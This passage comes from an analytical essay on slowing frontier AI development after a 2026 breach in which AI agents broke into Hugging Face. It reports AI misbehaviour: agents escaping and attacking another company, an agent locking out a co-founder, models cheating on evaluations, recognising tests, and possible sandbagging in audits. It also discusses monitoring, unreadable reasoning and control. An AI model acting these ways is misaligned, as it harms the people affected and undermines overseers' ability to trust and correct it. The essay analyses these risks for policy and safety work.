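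By that standard, nobody should have expected a federal law within four months of the breach. A proposal already exists in the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of a draft from June, before anyone outside OpenAI knew about the agents. The politics may also improve in January, when Democrats take control of both houses. But their 56 Senate seats will be too few to override a veto, and Trump dislikes anything that might hold the industry back.

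A voluntary scheme might also become more serious than it first appears. After the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, American nuclear companies set up their own inspection body by the end of that year. It gained influence partly because every operator knew that another accident anywhere could ruin them all. AI companies may come to feel the same way, although unlike power stations, they compete worldwide for the same customers.

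The breach differs from the older disasters in that nobody died. Hugging Face lost private code and other data, which is serious but less vivid to the public than a poisoned child or an oil-covered bird. The more important difference for the value of extra years is that AI keeps becoming more powerful while Congress debates, which oil tankers did not. Hammond put the time between large leaps in AI capability at three to six months, so a law that took 17 months would arrive three to six leaps after the accident. If progress were four times slower, it would arrive after about one.

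This is the strongest reason to think that a slower path would improve learning from accidents. It doesn't depend much on why the path is slow, but it does depend on people staying interested. In a September poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, and that alarm gave lawmakers a reason to act. If progress stalled for several years because of a missing idea, the alarm might fade, as Sandberg worried in 2010. Deliberate restraint might hold attention better, because governments would have to keep defending it.

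### Ignored, misread or badly answered

People can fail to learn from even a clear accident. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained in late July that few people seemed ready to accept what the breach implied. Some observers thought the disclosure was mostly marketing. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that it was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". His suspicion is understandable, because AI companies benefit when their models look powerful, but the agents really had broken into another company.

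People also get used to surprises. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, a roundup of reactions to the breach, recalls that sceptics used to dismiss forecasts because they needed "magical" amounts of money and computing power, which companies then obtained by ordinary means. People who raise the threshold for a warning shot after each surprise will never see one.

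By mid-August the breach was still not a huge story, according to the writer Jasmine Sun in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*. People were angrier about data centres. The two concerns then merged, and the researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew further attention to safety. In September, LaCasse reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that one group of senators was working on a bill largely motivated by the resignation. Lawmakers may find one insider's worries easier to understand than a breach involving a thousand agents and a message board.

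The midterm results show how alarm about AI can lead people to act on data centres instead. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports an exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress, another 33% called them a major factor, and 76% said they would oppose a new one in their community. Crowell & Moring describe the question about voting as covering both AI and data centres, which makes the answers harder to interpret. Democrats who had campaigned against data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, all long held by Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

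But voters' reasons had little to do with escaping agents. TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65% opposed data centres in their communities. Asked why, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% their utility bills, while 13% expressed a general distrust of AI and the industry. The year's most forceful response therefore restricted data centres without changing how companies test models in them.

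Restrictions on building data centres could still slow AI down, probably with less of a hardware overhang than a cap on training runs would bring. The slowdown would be a lucky side effect, since the restrictions are a response to noise and water use. Trump has threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres abroad, so companies can't count on moving elsewhere.

Industry influence can also weaken the response. In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress leaked. In *AI #191*, thezvi judged it similar to the FRONTIER Act but weaker.

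A badly aimed response can still be useful. Sun thinks the anger over data centres and the fear of rogue agents combined into a much larger movement than either would have produced alone. Voters who mostly cared about something else have made the new Congress more likely to pass AI safety rules.

Cotra, who took part in the investigation, wrote that the breach was far larger and more complex than any earlier documented case of misaligned AI, and that another jump of that size could be very dangerous. People who rely on warning shots assume that accidents grow in fairly small steps. If the steps are larger, the next accident might be too large to learn from.

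### How far use lags behind ability

People learn from existing systems through everyday use as well as through accidents. Rodriguez argues that people have "barely scratched the surface" of today's models, and that businesses and scientists could keep finding uses for them even if companies stopped building stronger ones tomorrow. If she is right, there is a large deployment overhang.

AI use in 2026 has been uneven, according to the available figures. At OpenAI, agents now do about three days of work for every day a human researcher works. Purchases by AI agents on behalf of consumers grew eightyfold in three months, according to Mowshowitz's November roundup, but from such a small base that they hardly affect the economy. Meta's Muse, a personal assistant that can connect to services such as a user's email, had fewer than a million daily users a few weeks after its launch, despite heavy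 promotion.

Customers don't always pay for the most capable model. Big Technology's *What I Got Wrong About Meta's Muse* reports that frontier models' share of AI spending fell from 53% at the start of August to 45% a month later, according to Ramp, a company that manages business expenses. The rest went to cheaper "standard" models. GPT-6 Astra costs $50 per million output tokens (words or parts of words), while Meta's Muse Spark costs $4.25. The share has risen and fallen before, so a single month proves little. It also measures spending, so it could change even if the number of people using AI stayed the same.

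Cheap models can also help close the overhang. A customer who finds a standard model good enough is using abilities that were at the frontier not long ago, though the gap between that customer's work and what the newest model can do may be as wide as ever.

### Why developers might welcome more time

In *Frontier Overhangs*, the business analyst Thompson (2026) thinks that slowing down would suit the leading AI companies. He was responding to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who in September called for the industry to pace frontier development. Thompson accepts that Amodei is sincere about safety, but argues that models have improved so quickly that several overhangs have formed, and that slower improvement would give companies time to reduce them.

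One kind of overhang is a gap between what models can do and what existing products let people do with them. Thompson's example is Claude Opus 4.5, which first persuaded many programmers to hand over whole projects. He had argued that the big improvement came less from the model than from changes to its harness, the software that gives a model tools and keeps it working on a task. If he is right, the ability was already there, and better software made it useful.

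In an earlier article he had expected this to make Anthropic and OpenAI very profitable, because they build both the model and the harness. He is now less sure, because he has built a harness of his own, though with difficulty, and Microsoft told him that it uses one harness with models from several companies. If customers can easily swap models, the companies that fund frontier research may not earn much from the capabilities they create. They would benefit from time to turn existing models into products that customers will stay with.

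Ramp's figures complicate the argument, because if frontier companies slowed down and the makers of cheaper models didn't, the cheaper models would catch up and customers would have even less reason to pay extra. Ramp's chief economist says that this competition already comes from other American models. Frontier companies would therefore gain from a slowdown mainly if it also applied to their closest rivals. That gives the leading companies a commercial reason to support common rules, which gives smaller companies a reason to distrust those rules.

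### Whether a slower frontier would close the gap

A simple model gives a sense of how quickly use could catch up. Suppose people are always closing the gap between use and ability, at a rate of 25% a year, while developers keep widening it. Measured in years' worth of ordinary progress, the gap settles at

gap = speed of the frontier ÷ 0.25

When the frontier moves at its ordinary speed, set to 1, use stays four years behind it. The table starts from that gap and changes only the frontier's speed. The 25% rate is invented.

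| Speed of the frontier | Gap after 1 year | Gap after 4 years | Gap in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | 4.9 years | 6.5 years | 8 years |
| Ordinary | 4 years | 4 years | 4 years |
| Half as fast | 3.6 years | 2.7 years | 2 years |
| Stopped | 3.1 years | 1.5 years | 0 |

Slowing frontier development narrows the gap between the models and their use, but a one-year stop removes less than a quarter of it, and developing models at half speed takes many years to halve it. If METR is right that development at Anthropic has become about twice as fast, the gap for that company's models is probably widening.

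People could also close the gap faster or slower than they do now. A business that expects a much better model in four months has good reason to put off redesigning its work around the current one, so slower progress at the frontier might encourage it to start. But slower progress could also dampen excitement about new models, which is part of what gets executives to pay for AI.

How quickly the deployment overhang shrinks also depends on what causes the slowdown. Under a cap on training, companies that can't sell a better model have a strong reason to sell more of the old one, though the extra chips they buy would add to the hardware overhang. When chips are short, AI companies ration use, as they did in spring 2026, so the deployment overhang might shrink very slowly. When a key idea is missing, part of the apparent deployment overhang may not be real. A firm may hold back from using agents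 because they can't learn on the job, and that won't change until somebody finds the idea.

More use also exposes faults that testing misses. In November the staff of a small company reported that an Astra 6.2 agent had taken over their group of agents, frozen the one in charge and locked out a co-founder. But customers can only find faults in the models that companies sell them, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model no customer had used.

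## Whether alignment lessons from weaker systems carry over

Alignment means getting an AI system to act as its developers and users intend. In iterative alignment, developers test or release a system, find out how it misbehaves, fix the faults and apply what they learned to its successor. Most of the benefit comes from avoiding the same faults in the next system. If this works, extra years before AGI are valuable because they allow more or longer rounds of practice. But it works only if the faults in today's systems resemble those in much stronger ones.

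Weaker systems will probably resemble AGI most closely if AGI is late because research is hard, since developers would then be improving the same kind of system in small steps. If AGI is late because an idea is missing, finding that idea could change the kind of system developers build, and much of what they know about language models might stop applying. If developers deliberately held back, the resemblance depends a lot on how quickly they move through the last few generations before AGI.

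### A series of systems or a single threshold

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, is the clearest defence by a leading company of learning how to align stronger systems from weaker ones. OpenAI used to expect AI to go suddenly from solving toy problems to changing the world. On that view, developers could only practise by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous, which is why the company at first withheld its language model GPT-2. By 2025 it saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. In such a "continuous world", developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so releasing models helps safety.

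Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages during 2019, which looks a lot like the approach it later claimed to have discovered. Brundage also thought OpenAI's new statement pushed the company towards releasing models unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of immediate danger. This is a weakness of learning from experience, because evidence of a new kind of fault may not exist until the fault has done some damage.

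OpenAI wrote that insights from earlier models or different training methods are "useful but not definitive" for future systems.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI doubt that alignment lessons from weaker systems will carry over reliably. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they divide AI development into Before, when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction, and After, when it would succeed if it tried. Developers can learn from mistakes they make Before, but one serious mistake After would leave nobody to learn from it. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, on the book's website, adds that an AI's mind is likely to change a great deal as it becomes superintelligent, so relying on lessons from Before also means relying on a theory of how minds change, which developers can't test properly until After.

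Soares has compared this problem with human evolution. Hunger and sexual desire made our ancestors leave descendants quite reliably, so an observer might have concluded that those drives were well matched to reproduction, but people later became clever enough to invent contraception. The comparison is imperfect because natural selection could not teach an ape the concept of reproductive success, whereas language models learn human ideas about good and bad behaviour from text before developers train their conduct.

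Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, replied to Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. They compare AI development to climbing a ladder in the dark, where each rung brings a reward but the top one explodes and kills everyone. Barak doesn't think experience with AI so far fits that picture. He also points out that they discuss accidents with nuclear reactors and spacecraft but not the many reactors that worked and spacecraft that returned safely.

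Defenders of the book answer that even if progress is smooth, developers still have to apply lessons from weaker systems to the first dangerous one. They are right, but smooth progress should make the gap between those systems smaller. If developers have studied a system only slightly weaker than the first dangerous one, their theory of how minds change only has to account for a small difference. A large jump after a stall or a pause would require it to account for a much larger one.

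### AI systems that correct other AI systems

Some of the best recent evidence on whether fixes carry over comes from Anthropic. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes how agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models. These included deception, invented facts, agreeing with users who are wrong, and giving in to "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules.

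Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, write up a method and train the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method had closed on three to five public benchmarks. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. They also hid one benchmark for each fault from the agents, to check that the model had changed and hadn't just learned the tests.

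Anthropic reports that the methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. In all ten cases, the leading method also improved the model on the hidden benchmark, and the gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. But when the agents worked against only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over. A developer who fixes a fault in the one setting where someone noticed it may therefore not have fixed it elsewhere.

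Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also had up to eight hours each to propose a method, and together they covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of about 150 noisy attempts.

A factor of 4.7 in size is also modest, since the agents started with models of only 2 to 7 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues therefore tried a test closer to the real problem, in which a weaker model helps align a stronger one. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found roughly 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap on a simulated audit. The released Opus 4.8, after the full training,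 scored 72%.

That is impressive, but the two models were almost equally capable, scoring 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a model could align one far more capable than itself. In earlier work, described in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents studied how to supervise a strong model with only a weaker one. Anthropic reports that they outperformed human researchers at this too.

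All of these results depend on faults that someone already knows how to measure. Chen and colleagues warn that some faults have no benchmark, because they are new or were too rare in weaker models to seem worth testing. Others may appear only when an agent works for days, so each experiment would take far longer than half an hour. The team expects that alignment could then improve more slowly than ability, where feedback is easier to get. They also didn't check whether their fixes survive extensive further training on other tasks, which models go through as they are made stronger.

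The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by retraining the same model in the hope of a luckier score. None of the methods reported in the study came from cheating. Agents that tried harder to cheat might have more success, and if people also hand more of the checking to AI, they will find it harder to know whether the work is sound.

### From one generation to the next

Companies have also tested whether their newest models repeat the faults behind the 2026 breaches.

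| Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: goes beyond its authorised target on a hard or impossible task | GPT-5.6 Sol, 48% | GPT-6 Astra, 0% |
| OpenAI: serious misbehaviour flagged in 54,000 simulated internal tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra, about half as often |
| Anthropic: severely harmful action in a replica of one incident | Claude Mythos 5, about 80% | Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, about 30% |

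The first figure is OpenAI's own, from a test it built after the Hugging Face breach. The sequence looks like iterative alignment working as intended, since the accident in July was followed by a new test and then a better model in September. Later that month, though, OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures. Evidently, a good result in one generation didn't guarantee one in the next, even when the two were closely related.

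Anthropic's investigation of its own incidents gives mixed evidence on whether lessons from weaker systems carry over. The models misbehaved in ways the company had already described in earlier models. They interpreted evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and they kept pursuing a task when doing so could cause harm. But the new cases were more severe, and Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed anything so serious. Knowing what kind of misbehaviour to expect was therefore not enough to predict how severe it would be.

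Anthropic couldn't find a single cause, although the tendency to explain away evidence had generally declined from one model to the next. Adding more alignment exercises to training reduced it further. This is encouraging, but Anthropic is cautious about its replica tests because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The results may not show how the models would behave in a real system.

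Faults can also appear when developers change how they use a model. Anthropic found that teams of agents produced solutions that were more effective but less aligned than those of single agents. A company that tested each agent only on its own could miss this. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together.

### Tests that models recognise

Developers need to see a fault before they can fix it, and models are getting better at telling tests from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models records of conversations and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. All twelve scored well above chance. Among the closed models, each company's newest was its best at this task.

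Size alone may not explain why models are getting better at recognising tests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that in open models this ability grew only weakly with size and depended more on post-training, so developers might have some control over it. Recognising a test also doesn't always change a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models that remarked on being tested behaved much the same anyway. But it also cites an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model seemed to know it was being assessed.

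A better score is now harder to interpret in iterative alignment, because it can mean that the new model has fewer faults or that it is better at noticing when it is being tested. OpenAI's fall from 48% to 0% could reflect either or both. In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues tried to guard against this by rejecting any fix that made a model more aware of tests, but how well that works depends on how accurately awareness is measured.

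Developers used to be able to partly get around this problem by checking the steps that reasoning models write out for bad intentions. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper in mid-2025 that called this a valuable but "fragile" way to watch AI agents. A year later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra as better aligned than its predecessor but harder to monitor through its written reasoning. Most of the evidence for the decline comes from tests in which researchers told the model to avoid detection, so it doesn't show that Astra hides things in normal use. Still, OpenAI concluded that it needs other ways to audit models.

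Written reasoning can mislead people even when it's easy to read. Anthropic initially treated its models' statements as good evidence of what they believed during the incidents, but later said it should not have made such strong claims. One-sided reasoning also misled one of its automated monitors.

A slower path would give developers longer to collect evidence that only real use of each model can produce, and to work on methods that examine a model's internal workings directly. But if models keep getting better at recognizing tests and their reasoning keeps getting harder to read, developers will learn less from each round of testing than from the one before.

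### Why time near the end is worth more

Many safety researchers would rather have an extra year shortly before AGI than an extra year now. Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts argues that researchers will then have stronger models to study and a better idea of what dangerous systems look like, and that governments may be readier to act. The AI Futures Project adds that going too fast is riskier at that stage, and that more capable AI systems can help with both safety research and government.

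Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour to run an agent and $150 an hour for a human researcher. If future models can do harder safety work at anything like that price, a year of safety research with them could achieve as much as several years without them. Forethought adds that a sudden jump could make a strong AI harder to control. The most promising methods use weaker, trusted models to watch the strong AI and help train it, and they work less well if it is far ahead of the trusted models.

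The benefit of extra time is hard to quantify. One critic of MIRI's position guessed that three years of work with nearly human-level AGI would make an AI takeover about three times less likely. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares would expect much less from those years, since they would still fall in the period before AI is capable of taking over.

A small calculation shows how the value of late time affects the case for a pause. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and it applies to deliberate restraint. Suppose N years of ordinary progress remain before AGI. A year of safety work counts as 1, except that work during the last year's worth of progress counts w times as much. Without a pause,

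weighted time = N − 1 + w

Now suppose developers stop for T years and then progress at catch-up speed s all the way to AGI. People gain T years of ordinary value, but the remaining stages take only 1/s as long:

weighted time = T + (N − 1 + w) ÷ s

The pause therefore gains weighted time if

T > (N − 1 + w)(1 − 1/s)

With N at 4 and T at 3, the result depends on the catch-up speed as follows.

| Catch-up speed | AGI arrives | The pause gains weighted time if w is |
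|---|---|---|
| 1 | Year 7 | Any value |
| 1.5 | Year 5.7 | Below 6 |
| 2 | Year 5 | Below 3 |
| 2.5 | Year 4.6 | Below 2 |
| 4 | Year 4 | Below 1 |

If progress rebounds at a speed of 4, AGI arrives exactly when it would have without a pause. People gain time with today's systems but lose as much time with stronger ones, which is worse for anyone who thinks time with stronger systems is more valuable. At a speed of 2, roughly that of the rebound in nuclear testing, the pause is worthwhile unless time with stronger systems is at least three times as valuable as time with today's.

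The formula leaves out a lot, including growth in the safety field, which could let researchers do more in the fourth year of a pause than in the first. It also leaves out work that can't be hurried however strong the models are. And it fails if AGI is so far away that developers finish catching up before they reach it.

The timing of the pause matters more than any of these. Suppose developers stop for one year, just before the last year's worth of progress, and then resume at a speed of 2. That pause gains weighted time for any value of w, because people spend the year with the stronger systems. When w is above 1.5, it also gains more weighted time than the three-year early pause at the same speed.

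Nobody will know for certain when the last year has begun. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project have median dates for the automated coder that range from 2027 to 2030. They all favour strong limits from about that milestone, but some want to start now, partly because a government that plans to wait might change its mind or notice the milestone too late. One of their proposals would let companies use an AI in their research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. By their modelling, this would slow progress more at high levels of ability, where they want the extra time, than at low ones.

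If progress is slow for other reasons, the extra time falls at different stages. When research is hard, every stage takes longer, so people gain time both early and late, and the value of w hardly matters. When a key idea is missing, all the extra time may come before the breakthrough, just as a pause followed by very fast catch-up adds time only before the catch-up.

### A harder kind of AI at the end of a longer path

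The extra years could also change which kind of AI becomes AGI. If AGI comes soon, it will probably be a descendant of today's language models, but it may not be if it comes in 2045. Forethought thinks today's methods might be unusually safe, because models learn from human writing first and so gain a deep understanding of human values. Developers can then train them to act on those values fairly easily. This would be much harder with a system that had learned from scratch by winning strategy games such as *StarCraft*.

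The worry that alignment lessons won't carry over is greatest when progress depends on a missing idea, such as continual learning. A model that keeps learning on the job might come to behave quite differently from the version its developers tested, so a clean test result would soon be out of date. Developers would also have little experience with such models when they first applied the idea using an enormous stock of chips.

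Methods can also change while progress is fast. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*, explains that Astra partly uses a "looped" design. An ordinary reasoning model writes out each step as text and then reads it back. A looped model runs its intermediate results through the same part of the network several times before it writes anything, so some of its reasoning never appears in words. Studies suggest that looped models can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power.

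OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited the looping so that Astra's reasoning stays readable. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said monitoring might get harder anyway, for reasons unrelated to the design. Most critics were less worried about Astra than about what would follow it. Kokotajlo expected other companies to go further even if OpenAI didn't, and asked for an industry standard on readable reasoning.

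A slowdown caused by a shortage of chips or money would make such savings more tempting, which could push developers towards AI whose reasoning people can't read. A cap on the size of training runs might do the same by rewarding developers who get the most out of each permitted calculation. In one online debate about pauses, a participant worried that a very different design might need a hundredth of the computing power and so fall under the cap. Another thought a cap could help, because developers might focus on building agents around existing language models, whose reasoning is fairly easy to follow, but neither participant had much evidence.

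Under the AI Futures Project's preferred scheme, governments would limit how much risk a company may run, as judged by outside assessors, instead of limiting its computing power. Companies would then have a reason to agree on safer methods even if those were ten times less efficient. The scheme would need assessors who could judge the risk of an unfamiliar design, and the group admits that the assessors' judgements would be subjective.

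Some of what people had learned would still apply after a change of method. Tests of how a system behaves would still be useful, as would experience with containing agents and investigating accidents. Techniques that rely on written reasoning, or on the way language models store ideas, might be of very little use. In the pause formula, losing earlier work has the same effect as raising w. If only half of the earlier work still applied, late work would be worth twice as much relative to it. An estimate of w would then rise from 2 to 4, and at a catch-up speed of 2 the three-year pause would turn from a gain into a loss.

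Forethought still thinks an AI takeover is less likely on longer timelines, because more people will have worked on the problem, they will know more, and takeoff will probably be slower. The slower takeoff depends on research being hard. If AGI is late because it had to wait for a new method, takeoff could be fast as well as unfamiliar.

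## How a slow period ends

A slowdown caused by a missing idea lasts until somebody finds the idea, and nobody can schedule that. One caused by a chip shortage eases over years, as new factories open. When the slowdown is deliberate, whoever imposed it usually has some say in how it ends.

How a slow period ends matters because an overhang does no harm while it is unused. Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts points out that if a cap on training is permanent and nobody can get around it, what companies could do without it doesn't matter. The danger comes from caps that end, especially those that end all at once.

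### Expiry, repeal and evasion

A law may expire on a set date because the government doesn't renew it. Companies would know the date years ahead and could time their chip deliveries and first big runs to match. Preparation helped the Soviet Union when it resumed nuclear testing in 1961, so a fixed date may well produce a bigger burst than a surprise would. A law can also lapse when a condition is met, such as new models passing a safety test. Companies would then expect the law to end without knowing exactly when, and they would have a strong reason to argue for interpreting the condition loosely.

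Repeal can come with much less warning. A court could find a cap illegal, or a government could change its mind after a "Sputnik moment", an event like the Soviet satellite launch of 1957 that convinces a country it is falling behind. Companies would be less ready because their chips would be in use serving customers, but regulators would be less ready too. A court ruling would probably leave nothing in the cap's place.

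Voluntary restraints tend to end because of competitors. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' abilities exceeded its ability to control them. It dropped the promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), citing what would happen if one developer paused. No overhang had built up from the promise, because the company had never invoked it.

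The AI Futures Project's plans for domestic pacing include a similar exit. It estimates that Chinese developers would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, and says the United States could speed up again if they came close to catching up. This is probably the worst kind of ending, since whoever lifts the limit does so in order to go fast. But a limit that lasts only about a year doesn't give chips much time to accumulate.

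Evasion is slower, and it gets easier with time. At the speed assumed earlier for Nvidia's H200 chips, a secret run of 10²⁷ calculations would need about 100,000 of them running for a year, which is hard to hide. If algorithms improve threefold a year, then four years later the same ability would take 1/81 as many calculations, or about 1,300 chips running for a year. An evader with 1,300 chips couldn't use most of an overhang, but news of the secret work might persuade the government to lift the cap for everyone else.

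Stein-Perlman advises deciding in advance what follows a ceiling, and perhaps raising the ceiling gradually. The catch-up formula gives a rough idea of how long a gradual rise would take. Suppose a ceiling on run size has stayed fixed for three years, and the government then raises it twice as fast as the industry's capacity grows, measured in orders of magnitude. Companies need another three years to close the gap. If the government raises the ceiling three times as fast, they need eighteen months.

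It's easier to let the ceiling rise from the start. Newman estimates that AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. At that rate, capacity after three years would be about 4.4 times the ceiling if the ceiling doubles every year, and about 35 times if the ceiling stays fixed.

### A limit on size or a limit on share

Most of the main American proposals of 2026 do not cap the size of training runs. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), the AI Futures Project's November proposal, would instead limit the share of its computing power that a company uses to make models more capable. Each company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, and publish the totals after an independent auditor had checked them. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company starts with 64% of its computing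 power on capabilities research and 19% on serving customers. The rest goes to safeguards and other research or sits idle. They suggest capping the capabilities share at 15% from January 2027.

When the cap ends, the company can return to its old share at once, because the chips are already in its data centres:

64 ÷ 15 = about 4.3 times as much computing power for capabilities

The length of the cap doesn't matter here. If the company's total capacity grows elevenfold in two years, so do both the permitted 15% and the 64% that it would otherwise have used. A fixed ceiling on run size stays the same while capacity grows, so the gap between them widens. The table shows how many times more computing power a company could use on the day each limit ended. It also includes the AI Futures Project's August floors for customers and safety research, which would leave 5% for capabilities.

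| Time since the limit began | Fixed ceiling on run size | Capabilities share cut from 64% to 15% | Capabilities share cut from 64% to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 | 4.3 | 12.8 |
| 1 year | 3.3 | 4.3 | 12.8 |
| 2 years | 11 | 4.3 | 12.8 |
| 3 years | 35 | 4.3 | 12.8 |

The 15% cap leaves the larger overhang for about the first fifteen months, and the fixed ceiling does after that. The columns measure slightly different things, because the ceiling limits a single run and the 15% cap limits all capabilities work. The 64% is only an example Larsen and Dean made up to show what a disclosure would look like. A company that spent 40% on capabilities would gain a factor of 2.7 when a 15% cap ended.

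A factor of 4.3 equals about fifteen months of growth in capacity. If a company used all of it within six months of the cap's end, its computing power would grow as much in those six months as it normally would in 21, a catch-up speed of about 3.5 for that input. A government could instead raise the share in four half-yearly steps, from 15% to 22%, 31%, 45% and 64%. The same backlog would then be spread over two years, and the catch-up speed would be about 1.6. Auditors would already be checking the share, so raising it gradually would require no new enforcement system.

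A share cap also slows algorithmic progress, since experiments count as capabilities work. In the production function for AI research used earlier, cutting the share from 64% to 15% with the same staff slows this progress to between 38% and 48% of its former pace. Ending the cap would restore the former pace, a speedup of 2.1 to 2.6 times. Researchers would have fewer unused methods at the end of a share cap than at the end of a ceiling on run size that didn't restrict their experiments.

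The jump at the end looks about three times as large under the August floors as under the November cap, but the difference is probably smaller in practice. The AI Futures Project assumes that published safety research would improve capabilities as much as another 5% of computing power would. On that assumption, companies would in effect have been using 10%, and the jump would be 6.4-fold. The group also wants companies to agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from outside. Otherwise a company could take on an outside firm as a customer, have that firm produce training data during the restraint, and save the data until the restraint ends.

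Regulators can only ease a limit sensibly if they know how large the overhang is, and companies might hide it. The AI Futures Project worries that a company could make its models do badly on purpose in audits. It thinks auditors could catch this by training the models further on the tested tasks and by having AI systems search the company's research for signs of cheating.

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a June 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, combines several of these tools. It proposes a hard cap on the total computing power a company uses for research, a tax below the cap that rises with use, and a ceiling on single runs as a backstop. If the cap is an absolute amount, its overhang grows 3.3-fold a year unless the cap keeps being raised, as with a ceiling on run size. However, the post proposes adjusting all of these limits as evidence comes in,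 and a tax is easy to cut gradually.

### Waiting periods and thresholds

Another of the August proposals would allow only AI systems at least nine months old to help with AI research. It does not restrict chips, so a company would gain no extra computing power when the rule ended. The company could, however, immediately use AI systems nine months newer for its research. If that doubled the productivity of its research labour, the production function implies that algorithmic progress would speed up by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.4, so this overhang is small.

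Nine months of progress is modest when progress is steady, but in a fast takeoff it could cover several generations of models. The AI Futures Project counts it as an advantage that the rule is most restrictive when takeoff is fast, and that people who doubt a fast takeoff would therefore have little reason to object. By the same logic, the release would be most abrupt in a fast takeoff, which is the case people fear most.

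A shorter version of the idea became prominent on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued for slowing it down. He wants a law that would make companies wait, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before they use a much more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, with an exemption for alignment and security work.

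The next day, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He generously assumed that the wait would apply to every small improvement. A 14-day wait throughout takeoff would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. The uncertainty is wide, but the result makes sense because a wait that recurs with each new model adds a little time to every round of improvement. A company that stopped waiting would have only the delay from the last round to make up.

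IFP, the Washington think tank, proposes that the government identify the kinds of automated research that pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If companies crossed a threshold, the government would encourage them to move chips and staff from that research to safety work or to putting existing AI to wider use. No overhang would build up before then. Afterward, the overhang would be like that of a share cap, since the chips would be in use elsewhere and could be moved back. IFP gives no percentages, but if the risky activities took up half of a company's capabilities work, lifting the restriction would at most double the capabilities work that remained.

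IFP stresses that this kind of pacing might still allow much faster progress than today's. Restraint that mild would create little overhang, but it would gain little time. IFP adds that if governments don't prepare, public pressure could lead to a blunter measure, such as a broad ban on data centres.

OpenAI's leaders want to limit the ability of AI models directly. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on a common ceiling on ability and stay below it until they could monitor their models better, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). One of his measures of ability is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. On a logarithmic version, where lower is better, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on a sample of OpenAI's own code. Eight days later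 Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits that rise as safety improves and as people become more capable themselves.

A ceiling on ability holds back all growth in effective compute, from both added capacity and better algorithms. If capacity grew 3.3-fold a year and algorithms improved threefold, the gap would widen about tenfold a year, faster than under any of the other designs. But successive thresholds would limit how much of it companies could use, so the spacing of the thresholds would matter more than the size of the overhang. If the second ceiling were a year of ordinary progress above the first, companies that passed the first could gain only a year's worth of progress before they had to stop and show again that their safeguards were good enough.

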